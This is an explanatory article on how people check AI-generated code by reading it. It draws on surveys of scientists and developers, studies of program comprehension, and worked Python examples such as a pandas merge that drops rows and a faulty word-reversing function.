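# Checking AI-generated code by reading it, and the difficulty of unfamiliar functions and idioms

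## What it means to check AI-written code by reading it

Checking a computer program by reading it means working out what each line does and judging whether it is right, without running the code. Programmers have long checked each other's work this way. The practice has spread since large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, became able to turn a request in plain English into a working program. Scientists and students with little training in software are now also checking code that no person wrote. How well reading works depends on what the reader knows. Someone who has never seen a particular function, or a shorthand used in the programming language, may overlook the line that contains the mistake, or trust it because the code around it looks fine.

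### How people come to hold code they did not write

Generated code is program text that a language model writes at a person's request. It reaches people in roughly three ways. With completion, the model proposes the next few words or lines in the editor as the person types, and the person accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. In a chat, the person describes a task, gets back a block of code and copies it into a file. A coding agent plans a change, edits the files, runs the program and corrects it over many steps, with little human input.

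The amount of code to read varies widely. A completion may be half a line that the programmer already had in mind. An agent's work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared program that somebody reviews before merging it. By September 2026 agents were writing the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, up from 17% in March, as Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. About 87% of those agent-drafted requests changed several files, against 79% of the others. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share of agent-drafted requests is at least this high. It also counts requests rather than lines, so the share is a poor guide to how much of the code is AI-generated. Google says that 75% of its new code was AI-generated as of April, subject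 to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share across the whole industry remains unmeasured, according to the same article.

### The basic terms

Suppose a teacher asks an AI assistant for code that finds "the three best scores in the class". That request is a specification, a statement of what the code should do. A specification can be a formal document or an idea in somebody's head. In the programming language Python, part of this one might be written as `assert top3([50, 90, 70, 80]) == [90, 80, 70]`, which gives the right answer for one list and stops the program if the code produces a different answer. Most specifications are looser than they seem. The teacher's request leaves open what should happen when two pupils tie, or when the class has only two pupils.

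Code is correct with respect to a specification if, for every input the specification covers, it gives an output the specification allows. The line `sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]` sorts the scores from high to low and takes the first three, so it is correct for the teacher's request as most people would understand it. If the teacher meant the three best *different* scores, the line is wrong, because a tie for first place would fill two of the three slots. A reader can't tell whether the line is correct without knowing which the teacher meant.

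A construct is a building block of the language itself, such as a loop or a condition. The `[:3]` in `scores[:3]` is a Python construct called a slice, which picks out the first three items of a list. An idiom is a compact way of expressing a common operation that experienced users recognise at sight. An example is `scores[::-1]`, which gives the list in reverse order. It is a slice that moves through the list in steps of minus one, but people who write Python every day recognise it as a reversal without working that out.

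Library functions are ready-made operations that a programmer calls by name, and the reader normally does not see the code inside them. For example, `statistics.median(scores)` finds the middle score using code in a file that came with Python. An unfamiliar library function is therefore a different sort of obstacle from an unfamiliar idiom. A patient reader who knows the rules of slices can work out `[::-1]` from the text, but the text does not show what a function does with an empty list or a missing value, so the reader has to look that up or guess from the name.

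Now suppose the assistant had returned `sorted(scores)[:3]`. This gives the three lowest scores, because Python sorts from low to high by default. A teacher who pastes it in and awards prizes based on the result has overrelied on the assistant. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or accepting it with less checking than its error rate and the stakes call for. Research on AI systems in general uses much the same idea. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes users who rely on language models beyond the models' warranted capabilities, and it counts both accepting wrong answers and relying on output without adequate verification. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. A teacher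 who accepts the correct line of code without understanding it may still have overrelied if the stakes were high enough, even though the right students get the prizes.

### Three questions and the knowledge they call for

A person checking code has to work out what it does, whether that is what they wanted, and whether it does it in every case. These questions are easy to confuse because deciding that the code looks right can feel like answering all three.

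In the strict sense, verification compares code with its specification, while validation compares it with what its users need. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on AI assistants uses these terms inconsistently, and that one influential study took "validation" to cover anything a programmer does to become more confident that the code matches their intent. When someone asks a chatbot for code, the specification and the need are often both in that person's head, and neither is very precise, so checking the code against either one means asking whether it is what they wanted.

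A realistic line shows how the questions come apart. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected several hundred accounts from researchers of a task they had given to an AI tool. The commonest kind was data handling, and one respondent described "a somewhat complicated join on two dataframes", which means combining two tables. In pandas, the Python library that many scientists use for tables, a simple join might look like this:

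`combined = patients.merge(visits, on="id")`

The `merge` call matches each patient with their visits by the identity number in both tables. By default, it keeps only the identity numbers that occur in both, so every patient who never came in disappears from the result without a warning.

Whether the researcher wanted that depends on the study. The missing patients don't affect the average length of a visit, but the share of patients who came at least once comes out at 100%, because everyone who never came has been left out.

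The line works as described only when each patient has one row in the `patients` table. If a clerk entered somebody twice, each of that person's visits appears twice in the combined table, again with no error message, and even the average length of a visit is slightly off.

To check all this by reading, a person needs to know the language, the library and the problem. A reader who knows only the language can see that `merge` is an operation on the first table and that `on="id"` is a setting. They need to know pandas to see what happens to unmatched patients, because nothing on the line refers to them. Only someone who knows the problem can judge whether those patients belong in the analysis and whether the clinic's records are likely to contain duplicates.

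A gap in any one of these leaves a question unanswered. An experienced pandas user who knows nothing about the clinic can describe exactly what the line does but has no basis for accepting or rejecting it. A doctor who knows the clinic well but has never used pandas is arguably in a worse position. The doctor is likely to assume that "merge" has its everyday meaning and keeps everything from both tables, and then to compare that behaviour with what the study requires. Even if the comparison is careful and sensible, it doesn't check what the code actually does.

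A reader can look up unfamiliar parts of the language or library, but a gap in their knowledge of the problem may be harder to fill, and they may not notice a wrong result because of it. O'Brien and colleagues note that scientists often write code to explore data, or to simulate systems that nobody can observe directly, so they do not know beforehand what a correct result would look like.

That matters because suspicion seems to drive much of the checking. In earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues summarise, Gu and colleagues observed 22 professional analysts as they checked analyses from an AI tool. The analysts started with what the tool had done, and when something looked wrong, they checked whether the resulting data made sense. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a line that looks ordinary, like the `merge` above, may never prompt an analyst to check the data and find the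 problem.

### Reading beside the other checks

Scientists report checking code by running it more often than by reading it. Running it on one input would immediately expose the error in `sorted(scores)[:3]`, but doesn't show what happens on inputs that nobody tried. Automated tests run the code on fixed inputs and compare the results with expected answers. This lets a computer check part of the specification, but only for the cases somebody thought to include. Documentation can fill a gap in a reader's knowledge of a library, but only if the reader suspects the gap is there.

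Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and can catch errors such as text used in a calculation that needs a number. These tools are useful, but a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 shows that no tool can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as it should. Another human reviewer may know the library or the problem better than the first reader, but has to find the time. Asking another AI model to review the code, or the original one to explain it, takes almost no time, but either can be wrong.

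Määttä and colleagues also mention "pattern matching", from a study of people who used the completion tool GitHub Copilot. The programmer glances at a suggestion to see whether it has roughly the expected shape. This is hardly reading in the sense meant here, though the two can look the same to an observer. The teacher's faulty line would pass such a glance, since "sorted" and "3" are both where a programmer would expect them.

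Careful reading can, at least in principle, show how code behaves in cases that nobody has tried. Someone who reads `sum(scores) / len(scores)` can notice that a class with no pupils would make the program divide by zero, without running the code. A test with thirty pupils would not reveal the error. Programmers disagree about whether anyone still needs to read every line now that agents run and test their own work, but the chance to notice untried cases is a large part of what they would lose if they stopped.

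### Why approving is easier than writing

Programmers who write code by hand find out what they don't know when they get stuck. Suppose the task is to remove repeated names from a list while keeping the order. A programmer who doesn't know how to do this in Python has to look it up, ask somebody or build something clumsier that they do understand. If an AI assistant has already supplied `list(dict.fromkeys(names))`, a common idiom for the job, the programmer may know no more but can carry on without understanding the line, because it is complete and it runs.

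Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls the obstacle that stops the first programmer a "built-in control gate". He argues that people can't contribute to a non-trivial task in unfamiliar code without understanding the code, and that their failure is visible to them and everyone else. A reviewer of an AI-generated change meets no such gate. If the change has passed the project's automated build and tests, nothing remains to show objectively whether the reviewer has understood it. Reviewers have to judge their own understanding, and people are often poor at that.

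Writing code by hand never guaranteed understanding it. People who program as a sideline have long adjusted code they only half understand until the output looks right, and plenty of hand-written software reached its users that way. Spinellis calls such work hacking rather than programming, which more or less excludes the problem by definition. Still, a programmer who writes code without understanding it usually runs into trouble: they get stuck, the program crashes, or the work takes three days instead of one. Someone who reads code without understanding it may have no trouble at the time, and may even finish sooner than a reader who stops to look things up.

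A tired reviewer can also approve human-written code without taking it in. But the author normally had to understand the change well enough to write it, and the reviewer can ask them about it. With generated code, the reader may be the only person who has had reason to understand the change before it goes into use.

Working conditions also discourage careful checking. Määttä and colleagues note that code can be harder to understand for someone who did not write it, and that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is to finish the task. Careful checking also takes up some of the time that the assistant was meant to save. A programmer with a deadline therefore has a reason to approve `list(dict.fromkeys(names))` on sight, and the project's records will contain the same approval whether or not the programmer could have explained the line.

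## How people say they check AI-written code

Project records don't show how people check generated code, so researchers mostly have to ask them. Scientists are a good group to start with because a mistake in their code can end up in a published result.

O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan who had tried an AI tool for programming. Nearly half worked in the life sciences, and the typical respondent had been programming for six years. Almost all had tried ChatGPT. Only 57 had tried an assistant built into their code editor, such as GitHub Copilot, although the university gave them free access to it. O'Brien then interviewed 14 of them, and ten shared logs of real conversations with the chatbot, so the study shows some of what people accepted as well as what they said about checking it.

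### Running, reading and asking

Eleven of the 14 said they ran the code and looked at the output. They usually glanced over the values in a table or checked that it had the right number of rows and columns. Some had a clear idea of the right answer beforehand, such as when they only wanted the same data in a different layout. Two mentioned writing tests.

Researchers disagree about how well this kind of looking works. Gu and colleagues, who watched the 22 professional analysts, reported that quick checks of a table's shape and column names were a successful strategy. In another study that O'Brien reviews, Ragavan and colleagues watched a spreadsheet user accept a summary table with wrong numbers because it had the right shape. Both results are believable, because a quick look catches errors that change how the output looks but can miss errors like the one in the `merge` example, where the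 table looks normal even though patients are missing.

Five interviewees said they read generated code line by line. A sixth described reading code that used pandas and NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. This person didn't use either library much and relied on "a basic understanding of their syntax."

Others looked for familiar patterns. A geoscience professor with 22 years of programming experience checked whether the loops, the function calls and their settings looked familiar, and described the result as a feeling of recognition. An expert's sense of recognition has some value, but the same professor had moved from Fortran to MATLAB and then to Python, and after several years still didn't find it intuitive when to use round, square or curly brackets in Python. `[3, 3, 5]` is a list of three numbers, while `{3, 3, 5}` is a set, which keeps only one of the 3s. If both look natural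 to a reader, a line that accidentally drops duplicates will look fine.

Four interviewees relied on the model's own explanations. One came across an unfamiliar function in generated code and asked ChatGPT what it did. ChatGPT replied that the function came from a certain package and solved linear programming problems (finding the best value of something within a set of limits). That made sense to the researcher, who was satisfied. Another decided to use a function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it".

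O'Brien calls this strategy circular, because an explanation is unverified until someone checks it against an outside source such as the documentation. But many interviewees were using a chatbot because they found the documentation hard to use. One had given up on the documentation early on because it contained too many unfamiliar words, and later had ChatGPT read it instead.

Asking for an explanation still seems better to me than skipping the function, if the reader does something with the answer.

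The model's explanation of the code gives the reader a name to look up and a claim to test on a small example. Relying on the explanation without these checks is risky, because if the model gets a function's behaviour wrong when it writes the code, it may well make the same mistake when it explains it. The explanation will then match the code, and the reader won't see the error by comparing them.

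### Turning to the model where reading is weakest

Most of the interviewees needed help because they had moved into a language or library they didn't know well, not because they were beginners. Four had joined a lab that worked in a different language from their own. One of these four did "99%" of their own work in R, a language for statistics, but had inherited Python code from a previous assistant. Three had switched languages to suit their collaborators. In the survey, 53% of respondents used more than one language as a main part of their research.

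This creates a selection effect, in which people tend to ask for code they would struggle to write themselves. A biologist who is fluent in R can write R unaided, but turns to ChatGPT when a colleague needs the analysis in Python. The biologist needs the model's help because they don't know Python well, which also makes its answer hard to check. A test of how well they read R would therefore overestimate how well they read the code they ask for.

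The several hundred accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected show the same pattern. One respondent was the only person in their group who used the statistics package SAS, so they had to write in R. Everything took them longer in R, and they turned to an AI tool for help. People who asked for debugging help were often facing error messages in a language they barely knew.

Professionals describe something similar. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers working on projects they knew very well. The developers found AI most helpful for the parts they didn't know. One was using Git hooks for the first time. These are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares changes. The developer reckoned the job would have taken three more hours without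 AI.

Not everyone uses the tools this way. In *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, Liang, Yang and Myers (2024) surveyed 410 developers in January 2023, when most of them were using completion tools. Of those who used an assistant at least monthly, 86% said autocompletion was an important reason. Asked where the tools worked best, respondents mentioned repetitive code 78 times and learning a new language or library 19 times. Developers have little trouble reading a half-line they were about to type themselves, so the selection effect is probably strongest among people who ask a chatbot for whole blocks of code, as most of the Michigan scientists did. None of these studies measured the size of the effect.

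### Three problems in the chat logs

O'Brien did not set out to look for failed checks, but found three cases in the logs.

A psychology PhD student asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper, including smoothing a recording and then removing duplicate events that came too close together. ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines of working code, but the smoothing window, which sets how much of the signal goes into each smoothed value, was twice as long as it should have been. One comment read "merge close bursts", but the code below it could never merge anything. The student accepted the program and noticed nothing odd until an interviewer asked about it.

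Finding these two mistakes takes different kinds of reading. Anyone who compared the window's value with the paper could have found that error. To find the missing merge, the student would have had to ignore the comment and trace the code below it with two events close together, to see whether it produced one event or two. O'Brien points out that the wrong window might not have changed the study's conclusions, since good results often hold up under reasonable changes in the analysis. But the student hadn't chosen this change and didn't know about it.

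In the next case, a social science researcher with one year's experience had taken over an online experiment from a former employee. The program was more than 1,000 lines long, and there were two versions of a check that participants were paying attention. The researcher asked ChatGPT which one to use. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling, and that version went into the program.

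However, the two versions did different things. One told participants to turn up their volume and try again. The other didn't mention volume and allowed up to two more attempts. A person had written both, so the difference didn't come from faulty generated code. The researcher's question sounded like one about programming, but the answer determined how the experiment would treat people who failed the check.

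In the last case, a life scientist gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of camera-control code and asked for a new feature. The new version lacked the lines that turned the cameras on. The scientist found out the next day, when there was no data from the night before. Reading the new program alone is a poor way to catch this, because every line in it might be fine. The scientist needed to compare it with the old program, which software can do automatically by marking each added or deleted line. In other logs from around the same time, ChatGPT had already dropped lines unexpectedly for this user.

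O'Brien lists the psychology student and the camera user among the five people who said they read generated code line by line. The student had even tried to teach newcomers to the lab to sense when the output was wrong. They may not have read these particular programs closely, or they may have read them and missed the problem. Either way, their stated habits were a poor guide to what happened in these cases.

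The logs can't show how common such misses are, because they cover only a few people and only the conversations those people chose to share. O'Brien suspects the misses aren't rare, because three turned up in such a small collection. Most interviewees were confident they could catch errors.

### What several hundred accounts add

O'Brien and colleagues put similar questions to a much larger group in the summer of 2025. Each respondent described a task and explained how they had decided that the AI tool's result was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 had enough detail for the researchers to sort them by type of task and type of check.

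Respondents said they ran the code in 52.8% of those accounts, inspected its output in 22.5%, and read the code in 19.4%. About 9% of accounts mentioned consulting documentation or another reference. Automated tests and asking the AI tool for an explanation each appeared in just under 3%, and review by another person appeared in 2%. Many accounts described more than one check.

How much you learn from running the code depends on the task. When people asked for a chart, just over half said they looked at the chart, which is probably enough if the request was to change the colour of some bars. In 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, running the code was the only check people mentioned. That is less clear evidence of a fix, since the error message may have gone away because the problem was fixed or because the new code skips the step that used to fail.

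Some respondents were more careful. One made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on those. This would expose the problem with `merge`, as long as one of the invented patients had no visits. Another respondent admitted to reading less as the code got longer and more complicated, and running it to see what happened instead. Longer code also has more places where a reader could miss an error.

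People reported similar checks regardless of how many years they had programmed. Experience was more closely related to confidence, which respondents rated from 1 to 5. Those with less than about four years' experience tended to be more confident in the tool's ability to do the task than in their own, while those with more experience tended to be more confident in themselves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that novices may be using AI for work they couldn't do alone, while experienced programmers use it to save time. If so, the selection effect would affect novices most.

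Respondents also rated their confidence in their own evaluation of the output. These ratings were not reliably associated with the checks they reported. People who said they had read the code averaged 4.27, against 4.09 for those who didn't mention reading it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of checks had almost no relationship with confidence (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Respondents' confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone were more strongly correlated with confidence in their evaluation, at 0.33 and 0.30 respectively.

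Two explanations are plausible. People may have done more checking than they wrote down, which would obscure any real relationship. Or they may partly be relying on trust in the tool instead of checking. O'Brien and colleagues can't tell which is right, and both may be. For now, a colleague saying they are confident in generated code is weak evidence that they checked it thoroughly.

The accounts were short, and the researchers counted a check only if the respondent mentioned it. Someone who wrote that they had looked at the finished chart must also have run the code, but the researchers recorded only the looking. The percentages are therefore better read as minimums, although some people may have exaggerated their care because they knew that somebody would read their answer. Each account also covers only one task. Reading the code is mentioned in 19.4% of accounts, but the other scientists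 may read generated code on other tasks.

We also can't tell from the accounts whether the checks worked. The researchers didn't have the code, and a respondent who missed an error would normally describe the task as a success. The psychology student would presumably have described it that way before the interview. Measuring how many errors people catch requires experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are.

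The survey also became outdated quickly. Only seven of the 506 respondents named Claude Code, a coding agent, as their main tool. O'Brien and colleagues write that their findings describe a moment that has already passed, and that scientists may come to spend more effort judging whether an agent ran the right checks.

### Professional developers

Professionals usually know their languages better, and more of them say they read the code. In the 2023 survey by Liang and colleagues, 74% of developers said they often gave generated code a quick visual inspection, 71% often used automatic checks such as syntax checkers, 69% often ran the code, and 64% often examined its logic in depth. Only 38% often consulted the documentation. In general, fewer developers regularly used the checks that took more time.

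Only 5.6% of the developers often had trouble understanding generated code. Among those who reported trouble, 25% said that unfamiliar APIs, the sets of functions that a library offers to programmers, were often the reason. The 5.6% figure may be low because developers were mostly accepting short pieces of code in languages they knew. But people can only report the trouble they notice, so the figure may not include cases where someone wrongly assumed they knew what a function did. Novices seem to struggle more openly. Zi and colleagues, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that novices had difficulty even with correct generated code.

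Interviews from the same period had similar results. For *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues interviewed 16 professional early adopters of AI tools between March and July 2023. Ten relied on reading the code, and ten checked its output. Seven tested it by hand, and four used testing tools. Only two looked things up elsewhere, and two asked the model to explain its code. One of the less experienced developers searched the web even when the code seemed to work, to see whether other programmers solved the problem the same way.

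One professional developer told Tabarsi and colleagues that a quick line-by-line read was enough for simple code. But reading didn't work when he asked ChatGPT to help fix some code he had found online, which he didn't fully understand and couldn't judge. He spent two or three hours thinking that something was wrong with his own input, when ChatGPT had actually mixed in syntax from other languages and produced code that "almost looked like Python".

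Three of the 16 preferred to retype or rewrite generated code instead of pasting it in, partly to understand it better. Several of the scientists in the 2025 accounts had a similar rule. This is slow, but it makes it harder to skip a line and brings back some of the effort of writing code by hand.

More recent figures come from a survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. Okuneva's *The AI trust gap* reports that 96% of the developers surveyed did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sixty-one percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code.

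Sonar has a stake in these results, and Okuneva doesn't say how many people answered. The contrast between 96% and 48% is weaker than it looks, because a developer who thinks the code is right 99 times out of 100 doesn't fully trust it, and one who skips the check once a month doesn't always check. Checking may not involve reading the code, either. The figures still suggest that plenty of developers sometimes commit generated code unchecked, which is plausible.

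The highest figure for reading comes from the study by Becker and colleagues, where 75% of the experienced open-source developers said in a questionnaire that they read every line of AI-generated code. 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes in a two-hour task. That could be enough to read every line of a small change, but the recordings don't show how closely anyone read.

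The same developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer with it. Their reports about reading could still be accurate, but the error about time is a good reason not to treat the 75% as a measurement.

| Study | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien | 14 scientists | Said they read generated code line by line | 5 people |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 506 accounts from scientists | Mentioned reading the code for one task | 19.4% |
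| Liang and colleagues | 410 developers | Often examined the logic in depth | 64% |
| Tabarsi and colleagues | 16 early adopters | Relied on reading the code | 10 people |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Said they read every line | 75% |

The questions were too different to conclude that professionals are about four times as likely as scientists to read the code. The scientists in the larger study had to think of reading and write it down themselves, while Liang and colleagues gave developers a list of checks to rate. People usually report more of a good habit when someone names it for them.

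Some of the difference is probably real. The open-source developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and another developer typically reviewed their changes, so they had good reasons to read every line and the knowledge to do it well. A scientist who has just moved from R to Python has no reviewer and lacks that experience with the code.

These figures don't show how developers decide that they have read enough. To find out, Määttä and colleagues have surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland and plan to interview 20 to 50, repeatedly asking each person why they prefer or avoid a particular check. Their registered report describes the method but has no findings yet.

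## How a reader works out what code does

Psychologists have studied how programmers read code since at least the early 1970s, so most of what they know comes from programs that people wrote. They describe two ways of understanding a program. In bottom-up comprehension, the reader works out what individual lines do and builds up to the purpose of the whole program. In top-down comprehension, the reader guesses the purpose early, from a name or a familiar pattern, and then looks for signs that the guess is right. Most people mix the two. When checking code, a reader who is looking for confirmation can miss a wrong line that someone working through every step would have noticed.

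### Building up from the lines

Suppose an assistant returns this Python code:

```
total = 0
for score in scores:
    total = total + score
average = total / len(scores)
```

Someone who has never seen the pattern can still work it out by tracing, which means going through code by hand with concrete values. If the scores are 50 and 90, `total` starts at 0, becomes 50 and then 140. `len(scores)` gives the number of scores, so the last line divides 140 by 2 to get an average of 70. After doing this once or twice, the reader can treat the first three lines as one unit that adds up the scores. Psychologists call such a unit a chunk. The reader then combines chunks into larger ones until they can say what the whole program does.

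Tracing is slow, but it shows what the code does, whatever its author intended. If the line inside the loop were `total = score`, the trace would end with an average of 45 and the reader would know something was wrong. Tracing also requires the most knowledge of the language. If the reader guesses what `len` does and is wrong, the rest of the trace may be wrong too.

Readers can also group lines wrongly even when they know every construct. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the exact output of ten short programs. One program looped over the numbers 1 to 4 and printed two messages for each, the second being "Done counting". In Python, indentation determines which lines a loop repeats, and blank lines have no effect. Yet 15% of answers wrongly put the second print line outside the loop when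 the two print lines were adjacent, and 59% did when two blank lines separated them. Experience made no significant difference to this mistake.

*Expert Programming Knowledge*, a 1990 review chapter by Détienne, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Nancy Pennington had programmers read a short program and answer questions about it. They were faster and more accurate on questions about the order in which the lines ran than on questions about what the program achieved, which suggests that readers often grasp the structure before the purpose. After modifying the program, they understood its purpose better and the order of its steps less well, so what people know about a program depends partly on what they have just done with it.

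### Starting from a guess

In 1983, Ruven Brooks proposed a mostly top-down theory in which programmers look for beacons, details that typically indicate a particular operation. In the example above, the name `total`, the starting value of 0 and the division by `len(scores)` are all beacons for calculating an average. Someone who writes Python every day may recognise the calculation without tracing the code.

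To recognise a pattern, a reader needs a stock of patterns in memory. In their 1984 paper *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich called these patterns programming plans. A plan for counting, for instance, has a variable that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time round a loop. They argued that experts also know "rules of programming discourse", the conventions for putting plans together. One convention is that a variable's name should reflect what it is for.

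Earlier memory experiments had supported the same conclusion. Experts remembered programs better than novices did, but lost that advantage when the experimenter scrambled the order of the lines. Détienne showed experienced programmers a Pascal program one instruction at a time and asked what they expected next. When they saw an integer variable named `I`, they took it for a counter and expected a loop. When they saw it start at 1, they expected a later line to add 1 to it.

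These expectations also affected what people remembered. After a debugging task, some of Détienne's programmers recalled a counter as `I` when the program had used `J`. One remembered the more usual kind of loop instead of the one the program used. Another recalled a separate subprogram for creating stock records, but the program had no such subprogram.

That is usually harmless and partly explains why experts read quickly, but it is a problem when the reader is looking for mistakes. In another debugging experiment, Détienne saw experts miss errors where they strongly expected a particular value and did not check that it was there. She thought this was more likely when people read their own programs, because they know what they meant to write. Someone checking generated code did not write it, but they may have equally strong expectations about what it contains because they wrote the request.

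Experts don't always read this way. Détienne found that they traced the code when it had no helpful names, familiar structures or documentation. They also sometimes traced code whose pattern they knew well. In a study she ran with Soloway, experts used concrete values to trace programs that calculated an average, apparently because experience had taught them to check counters inside loops, which often interact badly with the code around them.

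More recent accounts also distinguish readers by how much of the program they read. Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues explain in *GazePrinter* (2026) that a systematic reader tries to learn how all the parts affect one another, while an as-needed reader looks only at what seems relevant to the task. They point out that these labels overlap, and that the same person may read a program bottom-up at first and top-down when they return to it. As-needed reading is the obvious choice for somebody who wants only one change to a long program, but the change may affect a part they decided not to read.

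### Code that breaks convention

If experts rely on plans, unusual code should hinder them more than it hinders novices, who have few plans. Soloway and Ehrlich tested this with two versions of each program, one that followed convention and one that broke it. They removed one line and asked people to fill it in without telling them what the program was for. *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* reported two studies, and *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) lists the participants as 94 novice students, 45 advanced students and 41 people from industry.

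Experts did better than novices overall, and people completed the conventional programs correctly more often. But experts lost much of their advantage when the code was unconventional, because their performance fell further than novices'. Détienne notes that they tended to fill the gap in an unconventional program with the line that would have been right in a conventional one.

*Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)* (Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, 1983) shows how large the effect of convention can be, using a Pascal program that averages the numbers a user types in. The user types 99999 to stop, and the program must leave that number out of the average. The conventional version starts the sum at 0 and checks each number before adding it. The program was missing the line `Count := 0`, which starts the counter at zero.

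The unconventional version adds and counts every number, including the 99999, so it starts the sum at −99999 to cancel it out. The missing line therefore had to be `Count := -1`. If the user types 10, 20 and 99999, the sum ends at 30 and the count at 2, so the average is correctly 15.

Of the 47 students given the conventional version, 37 filled in the line correctly, compared with only 3 of the 44 given the unconventional version. (One sentence in the paper reverses these results, but its table and statistical test support the figures given here.) The unconventional program was shorter and had fewer nested parts, so it would have scored as easier on standard measures of complexity. The three who got it right took about four minutes on average, compared with 2.4 minutes for the 41 who got it wrong. Three people are too few to prove much, but a reader who noticed the odd starting value would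 plausibly slow down to trace the loop.

All of these students had completed at least a second semester of programming, so the experiment compares two versions of the code, not experts with novices. The unconventional version is also contrived, and few people would write it. Language models mostly produce conventional code, which an expert will usually read quickly and correctly. The risk is that an expert will misread a program that looks conventional apart from one value.

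Hansen and colleagues found that experience helped in some cases and hurt in others. One program defined its functions in a different order from how it used them. This slowed people down, but less so if they had more Python experience, presumably because real programs often do the same. A longer program filtered two lists and then found the numbers that the original lists had in common. 22% of participants answered as if it had compared the filtered lists, and people with more Python experience made this mistake more often. One person later said that using the filtered lists had seemed like the next logical step.

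Names can have the same effect. Another of their programs set a variable to 4 and called functions named `add_1` and `twice` on it, two times each. The functions don't return their results, so the variable stays 4, but a reader going by the names would expect 22. Around half of the participants got this wrong, although those with more Python experience were less likely to answer 22.

*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) reports that people predicted the output of Python programs correctly in 24 of 64 attempts with the original names, and in 31 of 59 after the researchers had changed the names. This isn't enough to conclude that readers are better off without meaningful names. With so few attempts, the gap could easily be chance, or the renamed programs may have been easier to begin with.

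### One function, right and wrong

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, print two versions of a function named `reverseWords`, both generated by Code Llama, an older code-writing model from Meta. The function should take a list of words, spell each one backwards and put the results in alphabetical order. One version does this. The other reverses the words a second time after sorting them. Starting from `["ab", "ca"]`, the two versions go through these steps:

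| Step | Correct version | Faulty version | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse each word | A loop | A list comprehension | `["ba", "ac"]` |
| Sort the list | `words.sort()` | `words.sort()` | `["ac", "ba"]` |
| Reverse each word again | No such step | The same list comprehension | `["ca", "ab"]`, in the faulty version only |

Both versions begin with `def reverseWords(words):`. The reader has to know that `def` creates a function and that `words` stands for whatever list the function receives. The function's name helps only partly, because "reverse words" could mean spelling each word backwards or putting the list in the opposite order, and it gives no hint of sorting.

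The correct version continues with `for i in range(len(words)):`. `len(words)` is 2, and `range(2)` starts at 0 and stops before 2, so `i` is 0 and then 1. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so these are the positions of the first and second words. A reader who thinks the numbering starts at 1 would conclude that the loop misses the last word and might reject a correct line.

The line inside the loop is `words[i] = words[i][::-1]`. On the right, `words[i]` picks out one word and `[::-1]` reverses it. The reversed word then replaces the original in the list. A reader who has only seen `[::-1]` used on lists also needs to know that it works on the letters of a word.

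The faulty version does the same thing in one line, `words = [word[::-1] for word in words]`. This is a list comprehension, which builds a new list by doing something to every item of an old one. It is easiest to read from the middle, as "for each `word` in `words`, take `word[::-1]`". The code is correct so far.

Next, both versions call `words.sort()`. The reader has to know that this puts the words in alphabetical order and changes the list itself. They might also need to know that Python puts capital letters before small ones, so "Zoo" comes before "apple". Both versions now have the right answer. The correct one returns it, while the faulty one runs the list comprehension again, which turns "ac" back into "ca" and "ba" back into "ab", and returns the result.

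The faulty version in effect sorts the original words by their endings. Somebody compiling a rhyming dictionary might want that, and reversing each word, sorting the list and reversing the words back is a sensible way to do it. An experienced programmer could therefore recognise the trick and assume the extra line was deliberate. They would have to compare the result with the request to see that it is wrong.

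A reader who doesn't know what `[::-1]` does and relies on the name and the comments is likely to pass both versions, because both have comments about reversing and sorting, as the request asked. The comments in the faulty version are "reverse the words", "sort the words" and "reverse the words again". The word "again" is a clue, and a reader who asked what the second reversal was for could find the mistake without understanding any of the code. But the comment also makes the line look intentional. Every comment here matches its line, unlike the comment about merging bursts in the psychology student's program, so comparing the comments with the code doesn't reveal the mistake.

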